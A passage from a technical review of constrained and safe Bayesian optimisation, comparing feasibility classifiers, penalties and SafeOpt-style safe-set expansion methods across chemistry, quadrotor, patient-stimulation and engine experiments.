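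| Filter, t = 0.5 | refused | 0.700 | 0.500 | B |
| Filter, t = 0.8 | refused | refused | 0.500 | C |
| Interpolation, t = 1 | 0.575 | 0.650 | 0.725 | C |
| Interpolation, t = 2 | 0.738 | 0.675 | 0.613 | A |

The cap in the second row replaces P with min(0.5, P). Without it, Hickman and colleagues found that the search often became trapped where P was close to 1, probably because P gets that high only near past successes, so a rule that prefers 0.95 to 0.60 keeps the learner close to what it has already tried. With the cap, the learner still avoids candidates that will probably fail but treats all others as equally acceptable. In tests on two artificial functions, with 40 runs of each version, the capped rules came significantly closer to the optimum after 50 queries, with a similar number of violations. Hickman and colleagues therefore used the cap for both weighting and interpolation in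 their main tests. A hard filter doesn't need a cap because it already treats all passing candidates alike.

Raising t makes the learner more cautious in the hard filter, where t is the threshold, but less cautious in interpolation. In interpolation, the weight on P is c^t, and because c is a fraction, a larger t reduces that weight. With c = 0.5, the weight is 0.71 for t = 0.5, 0.50 for t = 1 and 0.25 for t = 2. Hickman and colleagues write that a larger t means less risk, but this contradicts their formula and their own use of t = 1,000 to switch the classifier off. Their results mostly agree with the formula. In their hardest drug-design task, the violation rate rose from 14.1% to 20.4% as t went from 0.5 to 2, although it fell on two of the artificial functions and, slightly, in the easier drug-design task.

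With several constraints, P is usually the product of the separate probabilities. This assumes the constraints are independent, and Amini and colleagues cite results suggesting that modelling their dependence brings little benefit. Wakabayashi and Otsuka describe filters that instead give each constraint its own threshold. Such filters are looser than they appear, because a candidate that meets a threshold of 0.8 on each of five independent constraints may have only a 33% chance of satisfying them all.

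### Tests on artificial functions

Hickman and colleagues compared 11 strategies, running each one 100 times on every problem. Besides random sampling and the three rules at various settings, they included three strategies that make no use of a classifier:

- The *simple penalty* gives each failed candidate the worst value seen so far. Wakabayashi and colleagues did this with their failed films. The objective's own GP then spreads the bad score to similar candidates, which steers the learner away from them.
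- The *fill-in* strategy gives each failed candidate the value that the GP had predicted for it.
- The *no-filter* strategy leaves failures out of the objective model and chooses by α alone.

In all the tests, a query that violated a constraint returned no value for the objective. The acquisition function was an upper confidence bound with a weight of about 0.45 on the standard deviation, so it favoured exploration only mildly.

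The first tests used four standard functions of two continuous variables, to which the team had added forbidden regions. Each run lasted 100 queries. Each cell in the table below gives the average rank by cumulative regret, where 1 is best and 11 is worst, followed by the violation rate.

| Strategy | Branin | De Jong | Styblinski–Tang | Hyper-ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 9.15 / 27.7% | 8.20 / 45.2% | 8.75 / 55.7% | 8.45 / 45.4% |
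| Simple penalty | 6.12 / 3.2% | 6.90 / 8.3% | 5.86 / 6.6% | 7.51 / 8.7% |
| No filter | 9.10 / 83.1% | 9.74 / 93.3% | 9.21 / 94.0% | 6.62 / 63.3% |
| Fill-in | 8.72 / 81.6% | 9.54 / 93.3% | 9.47 / 94.0% | 7.36 / 65.7% |
| Weighting | 4.64 / 11.0% | 4.29 / 49.7% | 4.43 / 15.4% | 4.20 / 6.2% |
| Filter, t = 0.2 | 6.44 / 24.5% | 6.65 / 83.6% | 6.63 / 50.0% | 4.89 / 8.9% |
| Filter, t = 0.5 | 4.31 / 9.4% | 4.06 / 49.6% | 4.37 / 13.8% | 5.04 / 8.6% |
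| Filter, t = 0.8 | 3.52 / 7.9% | 4.93 / 16.0% | 4.34 / 9.9% | 5.04 / 7.3% |
| Interpolation, t = 0.5 | 4.29 / 14.0% | 3.66 / 49.6% | 4.60 / 16.5% | 7.89 / 13.8% |
| Interpolation, t = 1 | 4.80 / 13.7% | 4.07 / 50.7% | 4.12 / 15.0% | 4.51 / 6.2% |
| Interpolation, t = 2 | 4.91 / 20.9% | 3.96 / 53.6% | 4.22 / 15.5% | 4.49 / 6.0% |

The classifier-based rules generally learned faster than the others, but a different rule ranked best on each function. Ranks don't show the size of the differences, so a rule that was always slightly better would rank the same as one that was always far better.

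The simple penalty had the lowest violation rate on three of the four functions. However, it had higher regret, especially where the optimum lay close to a forbidden region and the bad scores from that region spread to the optimum.

The very poor results for the no-filter strategy are partly an artefact. A violation added nothing to its objective model, so the learner kept proposing the same forbidden point. Banning repeats would prevent this, and the software does ban them when the candidates form a finite list.

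The team also ran tests on grids of 21 by 21 options, continuing each run until the learner found the optimum. On the grid version of the De Jong function, the two strategies without a classifier differed widely: the no-filter strategy explored 3.3% of the options and the simple penalty 82.5%. The 0.5 filter explored 76.4%. Multiplying the average number of options explored by the average violation rate gives about 4 violations without a filter, 58 with the simple penalty and 57 with the 0.5 filter, even though the no-filter strategy had the highest violation rate of the three. False refusals probably explain the filter's poor result. If the classifier wrongly rules out the area around the optimum, the learner has to work through much of the grid before it gets there.

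On another grid, the forbidden options were scattered at random, so a classifier had no pattern to learn. All the strategies had violation rates of about 22%. The simple penalty still slowed the search, because each failure lowered the predicted value of good neighbours. With the penalty, the search explored 44.1% of the grid before finding the optimum, compared with 12.3% with weighting and 13.9% without a filter.

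### Perovskites and kinase inhibitors

Hickman and colleagues then replayed two searches from chemistry using existing data. The first covered 1,276 combinations of ingredients for a perovskite, a type of crystal used in solar cells. Earlier computer screening by another group had found only 111 stable, so the constraint ruled out 91% of the combinations. Only seven of the stable combinations also had the required electronic properties, and each run ended when the learner found one of these seven.

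The second search was for a kinase inhibitor, a molecule that blocks an enzyme involved in leukaemia. Chemists had designed a library of 270 molecules by combining 10 templates with 27 attachments. They tried to make 96 of the molecules and succeeded with 71. For the 174 they did not try, Hickman and colleagues used a model based on decision trees to predict whether synthesis would work, and another to predict potency. About 21% of the library counted as unacceptable, but nearly two-thirds of the pass/fail labels are predictions from a moderately accurate model. Given one molecule that the chemists could make and one that they could not, it would rank the pair correctly about 75% of the time. All the strategies were tested on the same labels, so the comparison between them is still fair, but the absolute numbers may not carry over to a real laboratory.

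In one version of the inhibitor task, the learner had to find the most potent molecule against a single target. In the other, it had to find all 13 molecules that offered the best trade-offs between three targets. The potencies for the two extra targets came entirely from neural networks.

Hickman and colleagues report the average percentage of the library that each strategy explored and the strategy's average violation rate. The counts below are approximate, calculated from these averages and the size of the library. Each cell shows the number of queries, the violation rate and the number of violations.

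| Strategy | Perovskites | Inhibitors, one target | Inhibitors, three targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 174 / 89.7% / 156 | 136 / 26.7% / 36 | 258 / 21.2% / 55 |
| Simple penalty | 54 / 80.4% / 43 | 32 / 25.4% / 8 | 146 / 13.8% / 20 |
| No filter | 114 / 86.9% / 99 | 21 / 32.8% / 7 | 137 / 30.4% / 42 |
| Fill-in | 74 / 83.7% / 62 | 35 / 28.8% / 10 | 146 / 13.8% / 20 |
| Weighting | 64 / 85.4% / 54 | 22 / 27.6% / 6 | 134 / 28.6% / 38 |
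| Filter, t = 0.2 | 73 / 83.9% / 61 | 22 / 28.7% / 6 | 133 / 25.2% / 33 |
| Filter, t = 0.5 | 52 / 74.8% / 39 | 29 / 27.8% / 8 | 158 / 16.2% / 26 |
| Filter, t = 0.8 | 74 / 78.5% / 58 | 44 / 19.9% / 9 | 209 / 11.5% / 24 |
| Interpolation, t = 0.5 | 60 / 77.3% / 46 | 30 / 28.5% / 9 | 164 / 14.1% / 23 |
| Interpolation, t = 1 | 63 / 76.1% / 48 | 29 / 32.5% / 9 | 143 / 17.1% / 24 |
| Interpolation, t = 2 | 50 / 78.3% / 39 | 28 / 27.7% / 8 | 145 / 20.4% / 30 |

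On the perovskites, the 0.5 filter roughly halved the length of the search compared with no filter and cut violations from about 99 to 39. Most of that reduction came from the shorter search, because the share of queries that were violations fell only from 86.9% to 74.8%.

The true saving is about 60 failed experiments, much lower than the average of about 180 that Hickman and colleagues report. Their figure can't be right if the search without a filter had only about 99 failures to avoid. It is close to 14% of 1,276, so they may have applied the relative fall in the violation rate to the whole library, although a typical search queried only 52 of its members.

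The simple penalty did almost as well as the 0.5 filter, with about 43 violations, or four more. That difference is well within the noise, since the standard error of the filter's search length is about 11 queries. Most of the benefit on this task therefore did not require training a classifier.

On the single-target inhibitor task, where most molecules were acceptable, the 0.8 filter led to about 9 violations before the best molecule was found, compared with about 7 without a filter. The filter reduced the violation rate from 32.8% to 19.9%, but it took about 44 queries to find that molecule instead of 21. Weighting led to about 6 violations, but these differences are too small to give a chemist much reason to prefer one rule over another.

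Filtering had a clearer benefit on the three-target task, where each search had to cover about half the library or more. The 0.8 filter had the lowest violation rate, 11.5%, and cut violations from about 42 to 24. The simple penalty cut them further, to about 20, and needed 146 queries compared with the filter's 209. The figures for the fill-in strategy and the simple penalty are identical on this task, including the standard errors, which may be a copying error.

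### Why a simple penalty can work

Gelbart and colleagues had found penalties much less effective. In one experiment, they tuned 11 settings of a neural network that had to stay under a million weights and whose training sometimes broke down. The weighted rule outperformed a baseline that recorded every violation as an error rate of 90%, the level of random guessing. They attributed this to the cliffs that the large values create, which a GP models poorly because it assumes a smooth function.

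The size of the penalty may account for much of the difference. Hickman and colleagues used the worst value seen so far, which is often much less extreme than the worst possible value and so creates a smaller jump in value between acceptable and unacceptable candidates. This penalty also adjusts as the search goes on. Amini and colleagues describe choosing a fixed penalty as trial and error, because too small a penalty lets the learner settle on an unacceptable candidate, and too large a one can slow the search or lead it to a poor solution.

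Perrone and colleagues also found that a simple baseline, an improved version of the penalty Gelbart and colleagues had tested, could beat weighted expected improvement. They urged other researchers to include the baseline in comparisons. According to the tutorial *Optimization with a priori unknown constraints*, the Atlas software library still gives failures a bad score by default, although it contains all of Hickman and colleagues' strategies.

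A penalty works best when failures cluster away from the best candidates. The objective's GP then acts as a rough acceptability model because it predicts low values in the areas to avoid. But it can't distinguish a candidate that fails from one that works badly. A separate classifier makes this distinction, so a failure next to an excellent candidate lowers that candidate's P but doesn't change its predicted value.

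### Choosing a rule

Hickman and colleagues recommend choosing a method according to how inconvenient a violation is. If a violation is little more inconvenient than an ordinary measurement, the researcher can use whichever rule should learn fastest. They suggest the 0.5 filter or interpolation with t = 1 when the inconvenience is moderate, and a filter with a threshold near 0.8 when it is serious. Wakabayashi and Otsuka similarly recommend weighting for violations that are undesirable but not critical, and a threshold for those that are expensive, unsafe or hard to recover from. Where no violation is tolerable, they point to methods that query only candidates predicted to be safe with high confidence.

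The advice to use a high threshold is sounder for a fixed budget than for a search that runs until it succeeds. With 100 queries per run, the 0.8 filter had fewer violations than the 0.5 filter on all four continuous functions. When runs ended only on success, the 0.8 filter had about 19 more violations than the 0.5 filter on the perovskites and nearly the same number on both inhibitor tasks. Hickman and colleagues name the 0.8 filter among the most effective strategies for heavily constrained problems such as the perovskites, but in their results it took about 74 queries on the perovskites, compared with 52 for the 0.5 filter and 54 for the simple penalty.

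The share of unacceptable candidates also matters, with a low share favouring rules that take more risk, as on the single-target inhibitor task. Researchers seldom know the share in advance, so Hickman and colleagues suggest estimating it from past experiments, the limits of the instruments or expert knowledge. Computing time matters less. In one test, finding the best candidate inside a 0.5 filter took about 250 seconds with a standard gradient-based method and 9 seconds with a genetic algorithm, both negligible if each query takes a day in the laboratory.

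The threshold applies to the classifier's predicted probability, so setting it to 0.8 also does not guarantee that 80% of queries will satisfy the constraint. If the probabilities were accurate and every query had passed the filter, at most about 20% would have been violations. The violation rate stayed below 20% on the continuous functions and the inhibitors, but it was 78.5% on the perovskites. The classifier may have been badly overconfident there because it had so few stable examples to learn from, or there may often have been no candidate that reached the threshold. Limiting the actual violation rate requires a separate calibration step.

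## Expanding a safe set from known safe points

Some learners must not violate a constraint even once. A crash may destroy a drone, and a painful electrical stimulus hurts the patient however much the learner gains from it. The chemistry learners found out where experiments fail by running some that failed, but a learner that must avoid every failure has to work outwards from its safe seed.

Most later methods build on the SafeOpt algorithm. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced it for problems such as choosing electrical stimuli for patients with spinal cord injuries.

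### One round of SafeOpt

In the original version, the objective is also the constraint: every query must return a value f(x) of at least h. A therapist might want the stimulus with the strongest muscle response while ruling out any stimulus whose response falls below h. Besides a safe seed, the algorithm needs a *Lipschitz constant* L, a bound on how fast f can change with distance. If L is 2, two candidates that lie 0.1 apart can differ in value by at most 0.2. Each round has five steps:

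1. The GP gives every candidate a confidence interval, μ(x) ± βσ(x). SafeOpt keeps the tightest limits found so far, so the lower bound l(x) never falls and the upper bound u(x) never rises.
2. A candidate x′ joins the safe set if some candidate x already in the set satisfies l(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h, where d is the distance between them.
3. SafeOpt lists the *potential maximisers*, the safe candidates whose upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound in the safe set. Any other safe candidate is almost certainly not the best.
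4. It also lists the *potential expanders*, the safe candidates for which u(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h for at least one x′ outside the safe set. If such a candidate turned out as good as it plausibly could be, it would certify something new.
5. From the two lists together, SafeOpt queries the candidate with the widest interval, u(x) − l(x), and updates the GP.

Suppose the threshold is 0, L is 2 and candidate A has a lower bound of 0.6. Since f can fall by at most 2 per unit of distance, it stays at or above 0 within 0.6/2 = 0.3 of A, and every candidate in that range is admissible. Suppose also that the candidates lie along a line at intervals of 0.05 and that the safe set reaches 0.3 to the right of A. The table shows three of these candidates.

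| Candidate | Distance from A | Lower bound | Upper bound | Width | Potential maximiser? | Furthest point it might certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 | Yes | 0.50 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Yes | 0.60 |
| C | 0.30 | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | No | 0.55 |

Candidate C is safe even though its own lower bound is negative, because A's lower bound certifies it. C can't be the best candidate, since its upper bound of 0.5 is below A's lower bound of 0.6. SafeOpt queries C anyway, because C might expand the safe set and has the widest interval. If the result raises C's lower bound to 0.3, the safe set extends another 0.15, to a distance of 0.45 from A. If the value at C is just above zero, the safe set hardly grows.

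A simpler learner would query the safe candidate with the highest upper confidence bound. In this example, it would query A and learn little about the boundary. Sui and colleagues compared the two methods on 100 random functions, with 100 seeds per function and 100 queries per run. SafeOpt had lower regret on average. The simpler learner sometimes got stuck at a local optimum because it neglected poor candidates just above the threshold that would have expanded the safe set to include better ones.

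### What the guarantee covers

No safe learner can promise to find the best candidate overall, so the theorem about SafeOpt uses a more modest target. Suppose the learner can measure f only to within an error ε. From a set S of safe candidates, one step of certification can then reach

R(S) = S ∪ {x′ : f(x) − ε − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h for some x in S}

Repeating this step from the seed until it adds nothing new gives the *reachable safe set*. By the theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ, every query in the run is safe and, after finitely many queries, SafeOpt recommends a point whose value is within ε of the best in the reachable safe set.

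The probability covers the whole run, not each query separately.

In return, the theorem requires a correct L and a known bound B on the function's *RKHS norm*, a measure of its complexity relative to the GP's kernel. It also prescribes very wide confidence intervals. Written as a multiple of the standard deviation, β is

β = √(2B + 300 γ log³(t/δ))

where t is the number of the round and γ measures how much t queries could reveal about the function. Even if γ were only 1, the formula would give a β above 200 in round 10 with δ = 0.05. Intervals of that width would certify almost nothing, so the experiments on real systems use values such as 2 or 3, for which this theorem offers no guarantee.

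The theorem doesn't cover safe candidates that are separated from the known safe points by an unsafe region. When x certifies x′, it also certifies every point that is closer to x than x′ is, so a step can't cross such a region.

The learner can also fail to reach all of a single connected safe region. With L = 2, ε = 0.1 and candidates 0.05 apart, a candidate can certify its neighbour only if its true value is at least 0.2. A strip of safe candidates with values between 0 and 0.2 would therefore stop the expansion just as an unsafe strip would. Setting L too high has the same effect, since doubling L halves the distance at which a candidate can certify another.

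The distance between candidates need not be physical. Sui and colleagues also tested SafeOpt on film recommendations, counting a suggestion as a violation if the user had rated the film below the average of all ratings. They described each film by 20 features learned from other users' ratings, so that films with similar audiences were close together. For a user whose seed was *Return of the Jedi*, SafeOpt first suggested *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all of which the user had rated above the threshold. An ordinary upper-confidence learner's fourth suggestion, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, was a violation. Over 300 rounds per user, SafeOpt did make unsafe suggestions, but very rarely.

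### Certifying from the GP alone

Engineers seldom know the Lipschitz constant of a function they have not yet measured. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) removes the constant from the algorithm and treats a candidate as safe if its own lower bound, μ(x) − βσ(x), is at least h. With h = 0 and β = 2, a candidate with a predicted value of 0.5 passes if its standard deviation is 0.2, which gives a lower bound of 0.1, but fails if its standard deviation is 0.3, which gives −0.1.

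The algorithm also needs a new way to find potential expanders. It updates the GP as if it had queried a safe candidate x and observed the upper bound u(x), then checks whether any new candidate would pass. Doing this for every safe candidate would be slow, so the algorithm checks only those whose intervals are wider than any potential maximiser's, starting with the widest, and stops at the first expander it finds.

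This version still assumes that f changes gradually, but the kernel now encodes that assumption. The kernel's *length scale* sets how far apart two candidates must be before the value of f at one gives little information about its value at the other. A short length scale makes the learner cautious and slow, while one that is too long lets it certify candidates without real evidence about them.

The team tested the method on a small commercial quadrotor that had to move one metre sideways. The learner adjusted two settings of the position controller, choosing from 10,000 combinations, some of which would certainly have caused a crash. It started from a sluggish but stable controller. The threshold had to be below that controller's performance to leave a margin for certifying nearby combinations as safe. In 30 flights, the learner found a fast, smooth controller without ever trying an unsafe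 combination. An ordinary Bayesian optimiser would have started with the combination it was most uncertain about, which made the quadrotor unstable.

In these flights, the learner kept its first three queries close together to establish what was safe around the starting point. It then took longer steps to expand the safe set, and finally sampled densely around the best settings.

### Expanding first and optimising later

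SafeOpt chooses between expanding the safe set and optimising by comparing the widths of confidence intervals. This works when one function is both objective and constraint. It makes less sense when, for example, the objective is a robot's gripping force and the constraint is a temperature, because a width in newtons can't be compared with a width in degrees.

*Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) introduces StageOpt, which avoids the comparison by splitting the run into two stages. In the first stage, the learner queries only potential expanders, always choosing the one whose safety is most uncertain. Once the safe set stops growing, the learner runs an ordinary optimiser, such as the upper confidence bound, within that set. The learner needs to measure only safety in the first stage. For example, a therapist could begin by asking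 a patient only about comfort, and later test how well a stimulus works.

The team compared the two algorithms on random functions over a grid of 625 candidates. They made the safety functions vary ten times less than the objective, so that the widths differed in scale. StageOpt expanded the safe set at least as fast as SafeOpt and found good candidates sooner. With only one safety function, the two performed similarly.

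The same tests included expected improvement weighted by the probability of acceptability, a rule that Gelbart and colleagues developed for constraints whose violation is tolerable. To match an overall failure probability of 10% across 100 queries, the team limited the rule to a failure probability of 0.1% per query. This limit made the search so cautious that it missed the optimum.

StageOpt also chose stimulation patterns for a tetraplegic patient with an electrode array on the spinal cord, who took part in 564 gripping trials over 10 weeks. It never chose an unsafe pattern. The physicians were confident that it had found the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials, and after about 400 its patterns clearly outperformed the physicians' best choice. However, the study had only one patient, and the model assumed that the patient's response to a given stimulus stayed the same. Recovery or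 practice during the 10 weeks could account for some of the later improvement.

### Testing safety only where it matters

Mapping the whole safe region can take hundreds of trials, and much of the map may be useless. If the best candidate is already known to be safe, there is no benefit in locating distant parts of the boundary exactly. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) therefore introduces GoOSE (Goal Oriented Safe Exploration), an add-on for any learner that proposes candidates without regard to safety, such as an ordinary Bayesian optimiser.

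GoOSE keeps two sets. The pessimistic set holds the candidates that it can certify from lower bounds, as SafeOpt does. The optimistic set uses upper bounds instead, so it holds every candidate that might still turn out to be safely reachable. The two sets work together as follows:

1. The optimiser suggests a candidate from the optimistic set.
2. If the suggestion is also in the pessimistic set, the learner queries it immediately.
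3. If not, GoOSE gives priority to uncertain candidates that could serve as stepping stones towards the suggestion. It then queries a safe candidate that might certify one of them, and measures only its safety.
4. GoOSE repeats step 3 until it has either certified the suggestion or removed it from the optimistic set. After a removal, the optimiser has to suggest something else.

In the worked example above, SafeOpt queried C to push the boundary outwards. If the optimiser suggested A, GoOSE would query A and not C.

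Turchetta and colleagues proved that, with high probability, GoOSE makes only safe queries, whatever rule it uses to choose stepping stones. In the worst case, it may still have to explore the entire reachable safe set, and its bound on the number of safety tests has the same form as SafeOpt's. Any saving therefore depends on the optimiser suggesting points that need few tests.

The experiments compared GoOSE with SafeOpt and StageOpt on 40 random functions of one variable and 10 of two variables, counting safety tests and ordinary queries together. GoOSE's average regret fell faster than SafeOpt's or StageOpt's. The advantage was greater with two variables, where the boundary has more points that don't matter to the optimiser. The paper reports these results only as curves. The constraint was identical to the objective, so the tests don't show how well GoOSE works when the two are unrelated.

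The GoOSE paper gives precise figures for a different task, in which a robot had to find a safe path to a goal. The baseline was SMDP, a 2016 extension of SafeOpt that also requires the robot to be able to return from wherever it goes. On 800 artificial maps, GoOSE needed about 2.5 times fewer samples than SMDP to find its first path. On maps of 16 real sites on Mars, with a limit of 25° on the slope that a simulated rover could climb, it needed 30% as many samples as SMDP. Much of this advantage comes from knowing the goal, which SMDP cannot use.

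A third method, SEO, needed 38% as many samples as SMDP on the Mars maps. Its exploration cost was only 0.7% of SMDP's, compared with 12.7% for GoOSE, because SEO is designed to minimise this cost. But it isn't guaranteed to find a safe path when one exists. GoOSE is therefore the better choice when the priority is to limit measurements, though it may not be when the priority is to limit movement.

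### Choosing the query that reveals most about safety

All these methods check every candidate in a finite list, which becomes impractical as the number of settings grows. Five settings with 100 values each give ten billion candidates. The methods also assume that querying a candidate with a wide confidence interval will be useful, but the query can show the value of that candidate and almost nothing about whether others are safe.

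Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, instead choose the safe query that gives the most information about whether other candidates are safe. In information theory, a candidate with a 50% probability of being safe carries one bit of uncertainty, whereas one with a 99% probability carries only about 0.08 bits. A query is therefore worth little if its result could affect only candidates that are already almost certain to be safe or unsafe.

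The method calculates this from the GP alone, so it needs no Lipschitz constant and works on continuous ranges without a grid. To optimise as well as explore, Bottero and colleagues combine the criterion with a standard acquisition function. They prove that the learner can find the best reachable value to any desired precision while making only safe queries with high probability. The learner still cannot find better values outside the reachable set, and the method still depends on the GP modelling the function correctly.

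### Learning an accurate model safely

An engineer calibrating an engine may want a model of its emissions at every safe setting, not just at the best one. Safe active learning serves this purpose. In *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Schreiter and colleagues (2015) used a GP classifier to separate safe regions from unsafe ones and chose the most informative query within the safe part. They derived an upper bound on the probability of failure and tested the method on holding a pendulum upright.

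The usual rule now is to query the candidate x with the highest entropy,

H(x) = ½ log(2πe σ²(x)),

among those whose probability of being safe is at least 1 − α. The entropy rises with σ(x), so the learner queries the safe candidate with the most uncertain prediction. Potential maximisers play no part, because a poor candidate is as useful for the model as a good one. Uncertainty is usually greatest at the edge of the safe set, so the search for information also tends to expand the set.

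Safe active learning has the same difficulty with separate regions as SafeOpt, even though it certifies candidates from the GP alone. *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer* (Li, Duennbier and colleagues, 2024) explains why. Far from all past queries, a GP returns to its prior, which typically has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the threshold is also 0, the probability of being safe there is 50%, well below the 97.7% that a filter with β = 2 requires. To certify a distant candidate, the learner needs data from nearby, which it can't collect without first certifying a candidate there.

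Li and colleagues calculate how far from existing observations a candidate can be certified as safe, using a one-dimensional example with ten noisy observations and a length scale of about 0.126. No candidate more than 0.56 from every observation can pass the filter, and the second safe region is more than 0.7 away. The limit loosens as observations accumulate. With 100 observations and the same length scale, the formula gives a distance of about 0.72, so the theorem alone would no longer rule out a jump to the second region. However, the formula describes the worst case, and they found that the GP's actual reach was shorter.

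A lower threshold would make distant candidates easier to certify, but only by assuming they are safe without evidence. With a threshold of −2, the same filter would accept every candidate by default until there was data to justify rejecting it.

### Borrowing data from a related task

A learner can cross an unsafe gap if it has evidence from another system about the other side. For an engine, this evidence might come from a simulator or from measurements of an earlier engine of the same type. Li and colleagues call the simulator or earlier engine the source task, and the system under study the target task. The source data may include unsafe settings, because nobody is hurt when a simulated engine overheats.

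Their main method models the target's safety function as the source's function plus a difference:

q_target(x) = q_source(x) + r(x)

Each part has its own GP. If the target's results have matched the source's so far, the model estimates that r is small, and the source data then count as evidence about the target even in places the learner has never visited.

Suppose the safety function has a total variance of 1, and the source data give a safety value of 1.0 at a distant candidate. If r accounts for 0.1 of the variance, the model predicts 1.0 for the target with a standard deviation of √0.1, or 0.32. With β = 2, the lower bound is about 0.37, so the candidate passes a threshold of 0. If r accounts for half of the variance, the standard deviation is 0.71 and the lower bound is −0.41, so the filter rejects the candidate.

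The inference depends on r being as small beyond the gap as it was near the seed. If the two tasks agree near the seed but diverge elsewhere, the first query beyond the gap can violate the constraint.

Li and colleagues compared this method with ordinary safe active learning on artificial functions and engine data. The violation counts in the table are the average share of unsafe queries multiplied by the number of queries. For the last two tasks, the team could not count the separate regions.

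| Task | Queries | Safe regions visited, with transfer | Safe regions visited, without | Violations, with transfer | Violations, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random functions, 1 input | 50 | 1.79 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Random functions, 2 inputs | 100 | 2.77 | 1.29 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| Branin, 2 inputs | 100 | 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Hartmann, 3 inputs | 100 | – | – | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| Engine, 13 inputs | 200 | – | – | 12.8 | 9.2 |

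On the first three tasks, transfer let the learner reach regions it otherwise mostly missed, without a consistent rise in violations. These tasks favoured transfer by design, because the team kept only functions whose target had at least two separate safe regions, each overlapping with a safe region in the source. The 1.29 for two inputs shows that ordinary safe active learning sometimes reaches a second region, presumably when the gap is narrow.

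The Hartmann function and another engine data set, with two inputs, had no such requirement. Ordinary safe active learning eventually covered the whole safe region on both, but transfer covered it with fewer queries. On the engine with 13 inputs, transfer again found the safe region with far fewer queries, although it did not make the final model of emissions more accurate.

The 13-input engine had the most violations. About 35% of its settings were unsafe, so random choice would have led to about 70 violations in 200 queries. The filter reduced this to about 13 with transfer and 9 without, but it was meant to limit the risk to 2.3% per query, or about 5 violations in all. Both versions exceeded that limit, which suggests that their GPs were overconfident.

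A more flexible way of linking the two tasks did worse on this engine, with about 18 violations. Li and colleagues think it overfitted because it had more parameters to learn from little data. Fitting the models at the end of a run also took 4,358 seconds, compared with 19 for the main method, which processes the 500 source measurements once and reuses the result.

Transfer doesn't help if the tasks are unrelated. At best, the model learns to ignore the source task and performs like the ordinary method. Some ways of linking the tasks don't allow this, so the model fits the target task poorly.

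### Pretrained policies

Even 19 seconds is too long if a machine needs its next setting immediately. In *Amortized Safe Active Learning for Real-Time Data Acquisition*, Li, Toussaint and colleagues (2025) move the calculation to before the experiment by training a neural network on many simulated experiments, in which GPs generate both the function to learn and the safety function. In the real experiment, the network takes in the results so far and the number of queries left, and outputs the next query directly, without fitting a GP or searching through candidates.

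During training, the network earns a score for informative queries plus a safety term for each query,

−log max(0.05, p)

where p is the probability that the query is unsafe. The term is 0.7 when p is 50% and rises to 3.0 when p is 5%, but it rises no further if p drops to 1%. The network therefore has a reason to avoid risks above 5% and no reason to give up information for any extra safety. When Li and colleagues removed this limit, safety dominated the score and the network stopped exploring.

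They tested the trained networks on two artificial functions and on data from a spacecraft simulation, an engine and a high-pressure fluid system with seven inputs. More than 95% of the queries were safe on every task. The resulting models were about as accurate as those from ordinary safe active learning, though their errors were slightly larger on one artificial function and on the fluid system. The networks chose queries 10 to 600 times faster than the other methods. On the fluid system, a query took less than 0.1 seconds, compared with 8.4 seconds for a GP method designed to be fast.

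The gain is in computing time, not the number of experiments. A 95% safety rate also allows up to 5 violations in 100 queries, which would be too many for a quadrotor.

The network has no theoretical guarantee of safety. Li and colleagues respond that the guarantees for GP methods usually assume well-chosen kernel settings, which engineers rarely have. But a GP filter at least calculates a lower bound for each candidate, which an engineer can inspect before the experiment. The network outputs only the query, and its tendency to choose safe queries comes from simulations in which the safe region usually lay around the centre of the range. An engineer who wanted to check each query would have to add a separate filter and lose some of the speed.

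## When the assumptions behind a safety guarantee fail

A GP filter's lower bound, μ(x) − βσ(x), is reliable only if β is large enough. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) found that every implementation of SafeOpt and its successors that they knew of set β by a rule of thumb, often a constant such as 2, 3 or 4, instead of using the very large value from the safety proof. Better proofs have since reduced the β needed for the guarantee, but they still require an upper bound on the function's RKHS norm, which engineers have no practical way to work out.

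A constant β can work well, and the quadrotor described earlier flew safely with β = 2. But SafeOpt is meant for systems that must not fail even once. An engineer can't tune the constant for such a system by trial and error, because a trial would reveal that a value is too small only by violating a safety constraint.

### What the norm measures

The RKHS norm is one number for how large a function is and how sharply it varies, as judged by the kernel. Suppose the kernel gives every point a variance of 1, and a function takes the values v and w at two settings whose correlation is ρ. Its norm must then satisfy

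‖f‖² ≥ (v² − 2ρvw + w²) / (1 − ρ²)

If the values are 1 and −1 and the settings are too far apart to be correlated, the norm is at least 1.4. If the settings are close together, with a correlation of 0.9, it is at least 4.5, because the function has to fall steeply between them. If the value were 1 at both of the close settings, the norm could be as low as 1.03.

The norm limits how far the function can differ from the GP's prediction between measurements. When the measurements have no noise, the error at x is at most ‖f‖σ(x), so the norm serves as β. Suppose the safety threshold is 0 and a candidate has a predicted value of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the true norm is 10, the value could be as low as −0.5, and the filter should refuse the candidate. If an engineer guesses a norm of 2.5, the lower bound becomes 0.25, and the filter certifies a candidate that may be unsafe. If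 the guess is 20, the filter refuses even a candidate with a predicted value of 1.5 and the same standard deviation, although the true norm guarantees a value of at least 0.5. Exploration stops if the filter refuses every candidate around the seed.

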